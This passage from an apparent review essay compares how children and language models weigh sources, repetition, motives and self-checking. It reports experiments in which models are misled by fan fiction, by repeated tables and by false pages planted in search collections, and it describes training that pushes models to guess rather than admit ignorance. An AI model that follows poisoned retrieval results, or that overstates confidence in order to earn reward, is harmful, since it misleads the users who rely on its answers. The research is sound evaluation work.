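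The dual-process account predicted this pattern, and also that room to reason would help. Reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did resolve conflicts much better. When given only one document, only Gemini improved, and it still copied from fan fiction 71% of the time. But this copying may have little to do with trust. If training rewards guessing over saying "I don't know", a model may give even an unreliable answer rather than none.

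Models also often copied from the bad document when they wrote a factual summary from one good and one bad document. The two documents contained different facts, so they didn't contradict each other. Facts from 4chan appeared in 41% to 54% of o3's summaries. In one case, Gemini's reasoning included a warning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs corroboration, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

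To check that the artificial documents weren't misleading, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites on the same events, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair. Gemini's error rate rose from an average of 9% on the artificial pairs to 24% on the news pairs, and GPT-4o's rose from 20% to 29%. News articles resemble each other more than an encyclopedia entry resembles a 4chan post, so the models had probably been relying partly on style. Ahdritz and Kleiman blame pretraining on unlabelled text, from which a model can learn to tell sources apart mainly by how they are written.

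### Impossible statistics

Style can mislead models within a document too. For *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace conversations in which four sources disagree about a number. In a venture capital version, an analyst uses a sample of 2,400 to estimate that 75% of a company's customers stay, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, so the analyst's is more than fifty times too narrow. All six models tested (Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1) identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when asked to review this claim alone.

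In the conversations, the researchers measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's number and *c* is the average of the others who took a position. If the others say 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 65.5%, the influence is 0.5. A plausible description of the analyst's method raised it considerably, and valid statistics raised it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones, averaged over three subjects.

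The venture capital and marketing versions differed in an important way that the average doesn't show. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should give impossible statistics no more credit than none at all. In the venture capital version, the strongest models roughly did this. The analyst had 60% of the total influence on Opus with no statistics, 72% with valid ones and 60% with impossible ones, and Sonnet and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. In the marketing version, the models rarely spotted the flaw even in isolation, so the credit they gave the impossible statistics reflects ignorance of statistics more than a failure to apply what they know.

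The public health version is the best evidence for Pradhan and Goley's claim. In it, a source reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. Opus and Sonnet caught the error at least 96% of the time when they saw the claim alone. Yet in the conversation, the source influenced both models more when it reported the impossible correlation than when it reported a valid one. In Qwen and OLMo, a simple classifier could detect from the internal activations whether the numbers were valid when the claim appeared alone, but it performed near chance when other sources surrounded the claim.

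Telling models to verify the statistics helped some of them. The instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05, so Opus apparently could tell them apart in context but needed the instruction to do so. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce only blanket scepticism, which fits Sonnet, whose trust in valid and impossible statistics fell about equally, but not Opus.

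### Favourite brands

Models that barely respond to an outlet's measured reliability can still have strong preferences among outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and several small Llama and Qwen models, on pairs of articles with the same meaning but different source names. The larger models clearly favoured some sources over others, and their favourites were mostly the same.

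Some of these preferences were sensible. When choosing research papers, models picked one labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was medicine and 19% if it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on trivial details. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its social media handle. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, though both give the same information.

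In a test with real news stories about 3,855 events, swapping the source names between left-leaning and right-leaning articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source did little to reduce their preference for certain sources, and sometimes strengthened it.

Guan found another case where the effect of the source depends on the subject. People rate a vague, profound-sounding statement as more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader, but usually favoured the scientist when the same sort of empty statement used the vocabulary of physics. They seem to rate a statement as more credible when it sounds like its supposed source, and a forger can easily imitate that.

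In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the newest models in any of these experiments. The 12 models include GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers, and the researchers compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

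These preferences could outweigh the quality of the result. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site, 19% when the model was neutral about both sites, and 2% when the preferred and avoided sites were reversed. Relabelling the same item with a preferred site's name made models choose it more often, so the name was part of the cause. Newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones.

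A model may have good reason to prefer one site over another, because a search result leaves a lot out and the site's reputation may be evidence about what is missing. Supplying the missing information did weaken the preferences. The older children in Bhatti's study similarly went back to an informant's reputation when they could learn little from her behaviour. Choosing a hotel because of the site that lists it is harder to defend when the hotel fails a stated requirement.

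Song and colleagues also showed how training could create such preferences. When they trained models on pairs of better and worse items in which one site supplied the better item more often, the models learned to favour that site. Balancing the pairs could reduce an existing preference. In a sense, the models had learned the site's track record, but then used it instead of assessing the item itself.

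### Motives

An accurate source may still have a reason to mislead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first tested whether models distinguish advice from information the source didn't mean to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones a picture contained, then saw another player's number. Like people, the models moved their estimates further towards that number when they had "spied" the player's real answer than when the player had offered it as advice, and further when they and the player shared rewards than when they competed.

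Reasoning step by step made the models easier to influence. In three of four conditions, they moved their answers more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, whereas people moved theirs about 35%. More reasoning helped models resist dubious documents in the SMeL test, but it evidently doesn't make them more vigilant in general.

Wu and colleagues then gave models recommendations from speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. They compared the models' reactions with a mathematical account of a rational listener, in which a speaker values an action *a* by the listener follows:

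*R*(*a*) = *λR*<sub>L</sub>(*a*) + (1 − *λ*)*R*<sub>S</sub>(*a*)

*R*<sub>L</sub> is the listener's benefit, *R*<sub>S</sub> is the speaker's, and *λ* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation, much as the child does in Shafto's model. If the speaker earns $1,000 whatever happens to the listener, the listener learns little about the product from the recommendation unless *λ* is high. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent research in which a model of this kind best captured how people respond to advice.

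The judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated with people's at above 0.9, compared with 0.64 to 0.87 for reasoning models. But on 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the models' judgements of the products correlated with the rational account at less than 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised this correlation substantially.

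### Why the results differ

Guan's and Ashkinaze's results seem to conflict, since GPT-5 was tested in both experiments but used reliability only in Guan's. There, it had a log of exactly how often each forecaster had been right. With a real outlet, it had to recall the outlet's reputation from scattered text, estimate its reliability, and then apply that estimate without a reminder. Models' ratings of outlets show that they lose information both when they estimate reliability and when they apply the estimate.

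But having the record in the prompt isn't enough, because Zhou's small models had one and ignored it. They could earn the reward by judging the answers directly, or at least by judging how convincing the answers looked. In the YouTube messages, too, the speaker's incentive was only one of many details in a sales pitch. Models appear to use information about a source when little else distinguishes the claims, or when the prompt makes them consider the source separately. Otherwise they tend to rely more on the content and style of the text.

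The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, including the models' size and training. A direct test would show models each of Ashkinaze's outlets alongside a log of twenty of its past claims and the correct answers. If models changed their answers much more in response to the reliable outlets, their main problem would be not knowing which outlets are reliable. If they didn't, knowing the outlets' reputations better would help them little. The test should also include some outlets whose logs contradict their reputations, because a model that still followed the famous name would be making the same choice as Corriveau's three-year-olds did with their familiar teacher.

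## Can children and models tell agreement from repetition?

Several mediocre sources who agree can be better evidence than one good source, but only if they didn't get the claim from each other. Suppose three witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If one witness says yes, the odds of yes become 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If the other two also say yes based on their own evidence, each multiplies the odds by about 2.3, which brings them to about 12.7 to 1. If the other two are only repeating the first, the odds stay at 2.3 to 1, however many more people repeat the answer.

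A moderate risk of copying removes most of the benefit of additional witnesses. Suppose each later witness has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise judges independently with 70% accuracy. A later witness then agrees with the first 85% of the time when the first is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) and 65% of the time when the first is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first is right by only about 1.3 (0.85/0.65), and three agreeing witnesses give odds of about 4 to 1.

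Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong, because people who err are then less likely to make the same mistake by chance. If the witnesses had to pick one of three objects, and their errors were split equally between the two wrong ones, their agreement would give odds of about 51 to 1 that they were right.

### Siding with the majority

Children follow majorities from an early age. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed three- and four-year-olds films of four women with three unfamiliar objects in front of them. A voice said, for example, "Show me the modi", and three of the women pointed to one object while the fourth pointed to another. The three-year-olds chose the majority's object 67% of the time and the four-year-olds 70%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

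Two women from the majority then left. The remaining one and the dissenter gave conflicting names for new objects. Both age groups trusted the woman from the majority more, although nobody was left to agree with her. In a second experiment, two women pointed with one hand each and the dissenter pointed with both, so each object had two hands pointing at it. The children still sided with the majority, so they weren't just counting hands.

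This was a sensible choice. The women pointed at the same time, so they could hardly have copied each other, and the children had no other information about them.

Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Four- to Six-Year-Old Children's Sensitivity to Reliability Versus Consensus*, made the majority unreliable. Their first experiment, with 63 French children, began in the same way. The three women in the majority then misnamed four familiar objects whose names all the children knew, for example by all calling a cup a sponge, while the dissenter named every object correctly. The women then pointed to unfamiliar objects again.

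| Age | Chose the majority's object before its errors | Chose it afterwards | Chose the dissenter's object afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| 5 | 80% | 66% | 20% |
| 6 | 86% | 72% | 18% |

The errors reduced support for the majority somewhat, but children of every age still preferred it to a dissenter who had been right every time. Bernard and colleagues conclude from their two experiments that six-year-olds reverse this preference. The six-year-olds in the table did not, so the conclusion must depend on the second experiment.

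An adult might also have noticed that people who honestly and independently misidentify a cup would rarely all call it a sponge. Such a strange shared mistake suggests that the three women were copying each other or had agreed on their answers, in which case they should count as roughly one bad informant.

### Noticing who copied

Four-year-olds distinguish between three people speaking and one person speaking three times. Kim and Spelke (2020), in *Learning from multiple informants*, showed them cartoon characters and a closed box. Two characters looked inside. One of these had no friends, and the other whispered something to two friends who hadn't looked. All three friends then said the box held a brush, for example, while the lone character said it held a key. The children tended to side with the three friends. In another version, the character with friends said "brush" three times while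 her friends said nothing, and the children showed no preference between brush and key.

In a second experiment, the character with friends didn't look in the box and said she would only pretend to know what was in it. Her friends, who hadn't heard her say this, repeated her claim. The children now sided with the lone character, who had looked. Each version had only 16 children, and the difference between the first two versions was barely significant, but the children's switch in the pretence version was much clearer.

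The three friends in the first version had only one observation between them, like the character who repeated herself. The four-year-olds discounted repetition by one speaker but not by her friends.

Children can do better when someone tells them that a claim is hearsay. *Thinking for themselves?* (Einav, 2017) describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues with two groups of informants. In one group, everyone had looked inside a box. In the other, only one person had looked, and the rest said they were relying on what she told them. Children aged three to five trusted the first group more.

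Einav's own experiment was harder because the children had to work out that copying might have happened. She tested 92 children with questions about Markovia, an invented country. Two groups of three young women, who had all been taught about the country, picked pictures of things like its flag and its favourite sport. Barriers kept the women in one group from seeing each other's choices. The experimenter said the women in the other group had been told to look at each other's choices, and they leaned over to do so before they answered. The women in each group always agreed, but the two groups gave different answers.

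| Age | Chose the independent group's picture | Chose the other group's picture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 51% |
| 6 | 41% | 45% |
| 8–9 | 61% | 29% |

Of 20 adults, 17 chose the independent group's picture every time. Every child could say afterwards which group had looked, so the youngest children had noticed the difference between the groups. But they seem to have thought looking was an advantage. One six-year-old explained, "because if they're copying, it might be the right thing."

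Einav points out that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey has defended similar reasoning. Somebody who repeats a claim may have judged it first, in which case her decision to repeat it is evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had argued earlier that a person who would repeat anything adds no evidence. Lackey is right about people who judge claims before repeating them, and Goldman is right about people who don't. If someone who hears a claim would repeat it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, her repeating it multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If she would repeat everything, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same.

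This is a reason to give the copiers some credit, but not to prefer them, as the five-year-olds did. The copying group would be more reliable only if its women had been better at judging each other's answers than the other women were at remembering the lesson. Nothing in the films suggested this, and no copier ever rejected an answer.

The studies give different ages partly because they test different abilities. Preschoolers can use the information that someone is relying on hearsay if they are told so plainly. Children seem to need several more years before they can suspect that a person who sounds confident doesn't know the answer, or is going along with her friends to avoid looking stupid.

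### Adults and the same expert

Eight-year-olds apparently understand the difference between agreement and repetition, but adults often fail to use it. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, cite a study of blogs that deny climate change, more than 80% of which relied on one person who had done no relevant research. To find out whether readers discount this kind of agreement, they gave 240 adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read the same four articles all citing one expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

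Four more experiments, each with 240 new participants, varied the design. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than among people who read one article on each side.

| Version | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, after picking out the sources cited | 14 | 11 |
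| Japan's economy, only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| A bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

In the first four versions, a single source was almost as persuasive as four. Readers were good at recognising which sources the articles had cited, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. In the fourth version, half of the readers had just said they would find separate sources more believable, but even they showed no statistically significant difference between one source and four.

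The readers may still have discounted repetition a little, even though the differences were not significant. Four different sources had a slight advantage every time, and the largest gap, six points, came from a comparison of only about 80 people.

The bear story shows that people can discount repetition a lot. If four articles quote the same student who saw a bear, it's obvious that there is only one witness. The economics example is less clear. Four economists may all have used the same government statistics, so the "independent" articles may not have seemed very independent. If four journalists choose to cite the same economist, a reader might also take this as a sign of her expertise. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to make that inference less plausible, but students can also choose the source they find most convincing.

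Later work supports part of this defence. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in earlier studies often wrote that an expert whom everyone cited must be especially credible. In another earlier experiment, people gave more weight to independent sources, but only when the materials strongly emphasised their independence.

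Their own experiments increased the number of repetitions. Participants first saw two social media posts from news outlets about genetically modified crops, one on each side. They then saw nine more posts on one side, three at a time, citing either a new expert in each post or the same expert throughout. After the first three, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. This happened whether the experts favoured or opposed the crops.

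So people eventually notice that they're hearing from the same expert. But if the later posts add nothing, the first few repetitions shouldn't have added much either. Both experiments also used the same topic, and most people have no strong opinion on it. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025) tested 78 adults on 60 real claims and found that most were insensitive to whether a consensus was independent. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% of them consistently preferred independent agreement.

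### When talking helps

One drawback of independence is that people can't correct each other. Suppose a logic puzzle is hard enough that each person has only a 30% chance of solving it, but anyone who solves it can show the others why the answer is right. A group of five who discuss it will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If five people answer separately and everyone who fails makes the same tempting mistake, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. With fifty people answering separately, the majority would almost always be wrong.

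Children seem to understand that independent sources matter more for some questions than for others. In *Does informational independence always matter?*, Richardson and Keil found that children and adults ignored independence when they wanted answers to abstract reasoning questions, but sought several independent sources for a kind of question where discussion was unlikely to help. Their 2022 paper, *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, reports three further experiments with 360 participants. For reasoning problems, children aged seven to ten and adults preferred a small discussion group even when the alternative was a crowd ten times as large. When reasoning alone couldn't settle a question, older participants were more likely to choose the crowd's independent judgments.

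To judge how much someone's agreement is worth, we need to know whether they could have caught an error, as well as whether they communicated with the source. A mathematician who checks a colleague's proof depends completely on the colleague for the argument, but her agreement is still evidence that the proof is correct because she could have found a mistake. A news site that reprints a press release without checking it depends on its source just as completely, but would have printed the release even if it were false.

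### One user, two tables

This problem arises for language models whenever a search returns several pages that make the same claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or product. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose the correct version. Because the subjects were invented, the answer couldn't have been in the training data, and because the tables had the same format, writing style couldn't influence the choice.

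To isolate the effect of a source, they asked each question with and without source names:

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first table's answer. If naming the sources raises it from 50% to 70%, the model has a 20-point preference for the first table's source over the second's.

The sources were invented too, so the models had only the type of source to judge by, with no record or reputation. Government agencies ranked highest overall, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which source was more credible, the answers mostly agreed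 with these preferences, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly favoured the opposite side. As in the experiments with real news outlets, a model's answers about a source are an imperfect guide to how it uses that source.

The ranking is a reasonable default, but it didn't hold when information was repeated. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's table with conflicting information from social media users, presented in three ways. The table below shows how much each presentation shifted the models' preferences, compared with one table from one user.

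| Evidence against the government agency | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users as its sources | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, both times from one user | 30.0 points |

A reader who counted sources would treat the first two cases alike, since two users disagree with the agency in both. The repetition in the third case should make no difference, because a user who posts the same table twice provides no new evidence. The models instead treated the first and third cases almost alike, and in both, all 13 ended up favouring the social media information over the government's. Their preferences depended mostly on how many times the information appeared and very little on how many people it came from.

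Kim and Spelke's four-year-olds did better than this, since they did not trust a character more when she repeated herself. Adults, however, tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and Schuster and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to it. The cause in models could be simpler than a judgment of truth. Documents often repeat their own details, so pretraining may teach a model that whatever has appeared twice is likely to appear again.

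Asking the models to assess the sources' credibility and telling them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't fully restore the original ranking. However, the models had to answer immediately and were small or old by current standards. Reasoning before answering helped models resolve conflicts in the SMeL test, and it might help here too.

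This experiment separates the number of sources from the number of copies, but it doesn't test whether models recognise independence. Two social media users who agree may have copied each other, and the tables don't show how either of them knew. A version of the bear story would reveal more. The model could read four articles that each quote a different student who saw the bear, or four that all quote the same student, with one opposing article in each case. A model that only counted articles would be equally confident in both cases.

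### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues also tried to train the bias away. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed. They trained the other, the student, on pairs of prompts that were the same except that the second repeated one of the tables. The student had to give the teacher's answer to the prompt without repetition, whichever of the two prompts it saw. The loss was:

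*L* = *λ* D(*f*<sub>t</sub>(*C*<sub>U</sub>) ‖ *f*<sub>s</sub>(*C*<sub>U</sub>)) + (1 − *λ*) D(*f*<sub>t</sub>(*C*<sub>U</sub>) ‖ *f*<sub>s</sub>(*C*<sub>R</sub>))

Here *f*<sub>t</sub> and *f*<sub>s</sub> are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the two answers, and *C*<sub>U</sub> and *C*<sub>R</sub> are the prompts without and with repetition. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. If the teacher assigns 70% to the government's answer and repeating a table has lowered the student's probability to 40%, the divergence is about 0.18, and training raises the student's probability back towards 70%.

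The first term preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Schuster and colleagues set *λ* to 0.2, so the second term had four times the weight of the first. They then trained briefly on the first term alone to preserve more of the original preferences.

The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. With an added prompt about credibility, the method worked well on these new sources. When a government table was set against a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table (21.5 points out of 29.6). Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government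 rose slightly.

The method teaches a model to disregard copies, but not necessarily to value real agreement. After training, the student's answers were more alike whether two users had a table each or shared one. This made the student more consistent, but the models had given a second name on a shared table very little weight even before training. A model could satisfy this loss perfectly and still give three independent witnesses hardly more credit than one. Another term in the loss could reward the model for shifting its answer further when a second source had its own evidence.

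### Agreement among models

A model can also read other models' answers, and may then copy their mistakes. When both of its peers were wrong, Zhou's small Qwen model solved far fewer problems than a model of its size could alone. Stronger models are harder to mislead on questions they can work out, as GPT-5.2 was when most of its peers were wrong.

Models that agree without having seen each other's answers may still not be independent. If they learned from much the same web pages, they may share a mistake from those pages. Asking five of them is a little like asking five people who read the same newspaper. Their agreement is better evidence for the answer to a calculation that each did separately than for an obscure date that all may have learned from one website.

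### Copies in the training data

Pretraining has no built-in way to discount a copy. In the earlier example, seventy statements named Canberra as Australia's capital and thirty named Sydney. If other sites copy one of the Sydney blogs forty times, each city has seventy statements, and the best prediction for Canberra falls from 70% to 50%, although the copies add no new evidence about the capital. Copied errors are an extreme case of the consistent errors in Krestnikov's experiments, which didn't cancel out as scattered errors did.

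Deduplication, or removing repeated text, is a partial remedy. If a developer deletes the forty copies, the best prediction returns to 70%. Developers can also deduplicate the documents a model searches when it answers. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this would have solved the problem in their artificial tests, but they warn that duplicates are harder to find in realistic collections and that removing them without regard to their sources would be inappropriate.

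Software can easily find exact copies, but it can miss a rewritten press release or forty bloggers who paraphrase one another. The documents that implanted false facts in Slocum's experiments came in many formats, so a filter that looked only for matching text would probably have kept most of them. A stricter filter could compare claims instead of wording and keep one document for each claim. That would remove the paraphrases, but it would also reduce the seventy statements about Canberra to one, the same number as for Sydney. To do better, a developer would have to know which documents share an origin. Citations, dates and shared mistakes sometimes reveal this, but a blogger who copies a claim without credit may leave no trace of where it came from.

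## What do children and models gain from checking claims themselves?

A child who can look inside a box doesn't need to work out which of her informants copied from whom. But looking takes time, so it makes sense to check most where falsehoods are most common. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) tested whether children do this.

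In the first experiment, 60 children aged four to six played a touchscreen game. They heard 12 statements about animals, each with an accurate picture, and said whether each statement was right or wrong. Half of the children heard only true statements. The others heard four obvious falsehoods among the 12, such as that zebras have red and green stripes.

The children then heard the claim that all zorpies, a kind of alien, have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses, and tapping a zorpie removed its glasses. After each tap, the child could accept the claim, reject it or check another zorpie. Every zorpie had three eyes, so the experiment measured only how much evidence a child wanted before deciding.

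Children who had heard only true statements checked an average of 2.2 zorpies, and those who had heard some falsehoods checked 6.6. Part of this gap came from children who checked all or nearly all of the 20. The difference remained when Orticio and colleagues capped each child's count at eight, but they estimated the typical difference at only one zorpie. Hearing falsehoods apparently made some children extremely thorough and many others only slightly more careful.

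The second experiment, with 62 children aged four to seven, varied the share of false statements from none to 80%. The statements now appeared as separate search results, each read in a different voice. Children checked more zorpies when they had heard a larger share of falsehoods, and the older children adjusted more than the younger ones. *Children flexibly adapt their evidentiary standards to their informational environment* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2023), an earlier account of the same experiment, shows that the size of this effect depends heavily on the most thorough children. A straight line fitted to the data rises by about five checks as the share of falsehoods goes from none to 80%, while a method that gives less weight to extreme cases estimates an increase of between one and two. With only 12 or 13 children at each level, the evidence that checking rises in proportion to falsehood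 is fairly weak.

In the second experiment, each voice made at most one claim about animals, so the children had no track record by which to judge any speaker. They seem to have judged the search results as a whole and then applied that judgement to a new subject.

Because the claim about zorpies was true, neither experiment could show whether the extra checking would catch a falsehood. Orticio and colleagues therefore simulated versions in which 10% to 40% of the zorpies did not have three eyes, using the number each child had actually checked. In every version, the children who had heard falsehoods were more likely to find an exception. A simple calculation gives the same result. If two of the 20 zorpies are exceptions, the chance of finding at least one is about 20% for a child who checks two and 59% for a child who checks seven.

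The extra checking didn't make children reject the truth, since 115 of the 122 accepted the claim about zorpies. But Orticio and colleagues cite research in which adults who had got used to a mostly false news feed became too ready to call true headlines false.

Orticio and colleagues suggest that protecting children from all falsehoods could leave them too trusting. This is plausible, but their experiments can't establish it, because the children faced a new claim only minutes after hearing the falsehoods. The falsehoods were also blatant, and checking was easy and gave a clear answer. Orticio and colleagues acknowledge that a child who doesn't notice misinformation has no reason to become more careful.

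### Five dolls

The children in the zorpie game had to check at least one alien. Ronfard and colleagues devised a test in which children decide for themselves whether to check, and *The Quest for Truth* used it with 144 children aged five to seven. An experimenter showed each child five nesting dolls and asked which was the heaviest. The children correctly picked the biggest, which weighed 168 grams. The experimenter then told them that the smallest, which weighed 16 grams, was the heaviest.

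When she asked again, 87% of the children agreed with her if she had a local accent and 86% if she had a foreign one. She then moved the dolls within reach and left the room for a minute. While she was away, 72% of the children who had met a local speaker picked up the smallest doll and at least one other, compared with 48% of those who had met a foreign speaker.

The children tested the local speaker's claim more than the foreign speaker's. If doubt alone drove them to test claims, the opposite should have happened, because in other studies children who must choose between two speakers tend to believe the one with the local accent. *The Quest for Truth* suggests several explanations. The children may have taken the local speaker more seriously and so been more surprised by what she said. They may also have thought that dolls from a distant country could work differently, or felt less free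 to touch things that belonged to someone unfamiliar. Only two women spoke with each accent, so differences between the women may also have contributed.

Feeling the weights helped children correct the mistake, but some still agreed with the experimenter when she came back. Of the children with a local speaker, 38% still said that the smallest doll was the heaviest, compared with 59% of those with a foreign speaker.

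Doubt probably increased checking in the zorpie game, where the children had just heard false statements. But the doll task shows that children also check for other reasons, and may leave a claim unchecked because they feel shy. So the number of checks is an imperfect measure of doubt in children, and probably in language models too.

### More testimony, or a result

People use "checking" for two things a language model can do. It can search a collection of documents or the web, which is called retrieval, or it can run something, such as a program, a calculator or a proof checker, and read the result.

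A model could check whether 7,919 is a prime number by finding a web page that lists primes, or by running a program that tries to divide 7,919 by every whole number from 2 to 88. The web page is more testimony and is only as reliable as the person who made the list, while the program would give the right answer even if every list on the web were wrong.

Tapping a zorpie is closer to running the program, but the children still had to put some trust in the pictures of zorpies, which were on the same computer that had just described zebras as red and green. Orticio and colleagues made all the animal pictures accurate so that the children would learn to rely on pictures.

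### Learning to search

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to search. *Search-R1* (2025) introduced a widely used method. The model reads a question, writes some reasoning, and puts a search query between special markers. Software then runs the search and inserts the results into the text. The model can then search again or give its final answer.

In the standard set-up, the model can search up to four times, and each search returns three of 21 million Wikipedia passages. An answer earns one point if it exactly matches the reference answer and nothing otherwise. In one common version, the model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the two right attempts become more likely. Queries that tend to lead to right answers become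 more common, although nobody has labelled any query as good. *ReSearch* (2025) similarly trained models to search without examples of the reasoning steps.

Searching makes models much more accurate when the results are good. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on factual questions, many with answers that change over time. Without tools, the models averaged 55% correct. Six of them also answered the questions with accurate search results, and averaged 94%.

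But the usual reward doesn't distinguish a model that checks an answer from one that copies the first answer it finds. It also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong guess. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and tested it on questions after removing the evidence for the answer from the collection. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

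They also added false pages to the collection while leaving the true passage in place. Eight pages that stated the same false answer in different words overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that various models had previously got right. This resembles the experiments on repetition in the previous section, but here much of the effect came from the false pages keeping models from finding the true passage. Three models followed the false pages 25% to 34% of the time when they had also found the true passage, and 70% to 85% when they hadn't. Questions on which a model finds the true passage may be easier in other ways too, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of finding it.

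The false pages filled the top search results, and models stopped searching once the results contained an answer. A model trained with the *Search-R1* method made about 2.5 searches per question in the original collection and 1.9 after Yang, Zeng and Li added the false pages. Adding eight pages with the true answer reduced its searches by the same amount.

A single false article can mislead a model even when it could check further. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built collections of articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They then put one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. The accuracy of GPT-5, the newest of the six models they tested, fell from 65% to 18%. The true articles were still available, and GPT-5 had up to 100 rounds of tool use, but it used its tools only 6.6 times per question, hardly more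 than the 6.5 times without the false article. People using the same search system scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although this was a small group tested on only one of the four collections.

The children in the zorpie game checked three times as much after hearing falsehoods, while GPT-5 barely changed its behaviour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the children had recognised the false statements about animals before they heard about zorpies, whereas the false article looked plausible and GPT-5 could discover the problem only by comparing it with other articles.

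### Searching and confidence

Shah and Ozgur also found that models remained highly confident after the false article had misled them. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared how searching and running code affect a model's confidence. They tested a three-billion-parameter Qwen model without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with that tool. The table shows how often the model was right in each case and its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three.

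| Test | Accuracy: no tool | Instructed | Trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 97% | 90% | 88% |
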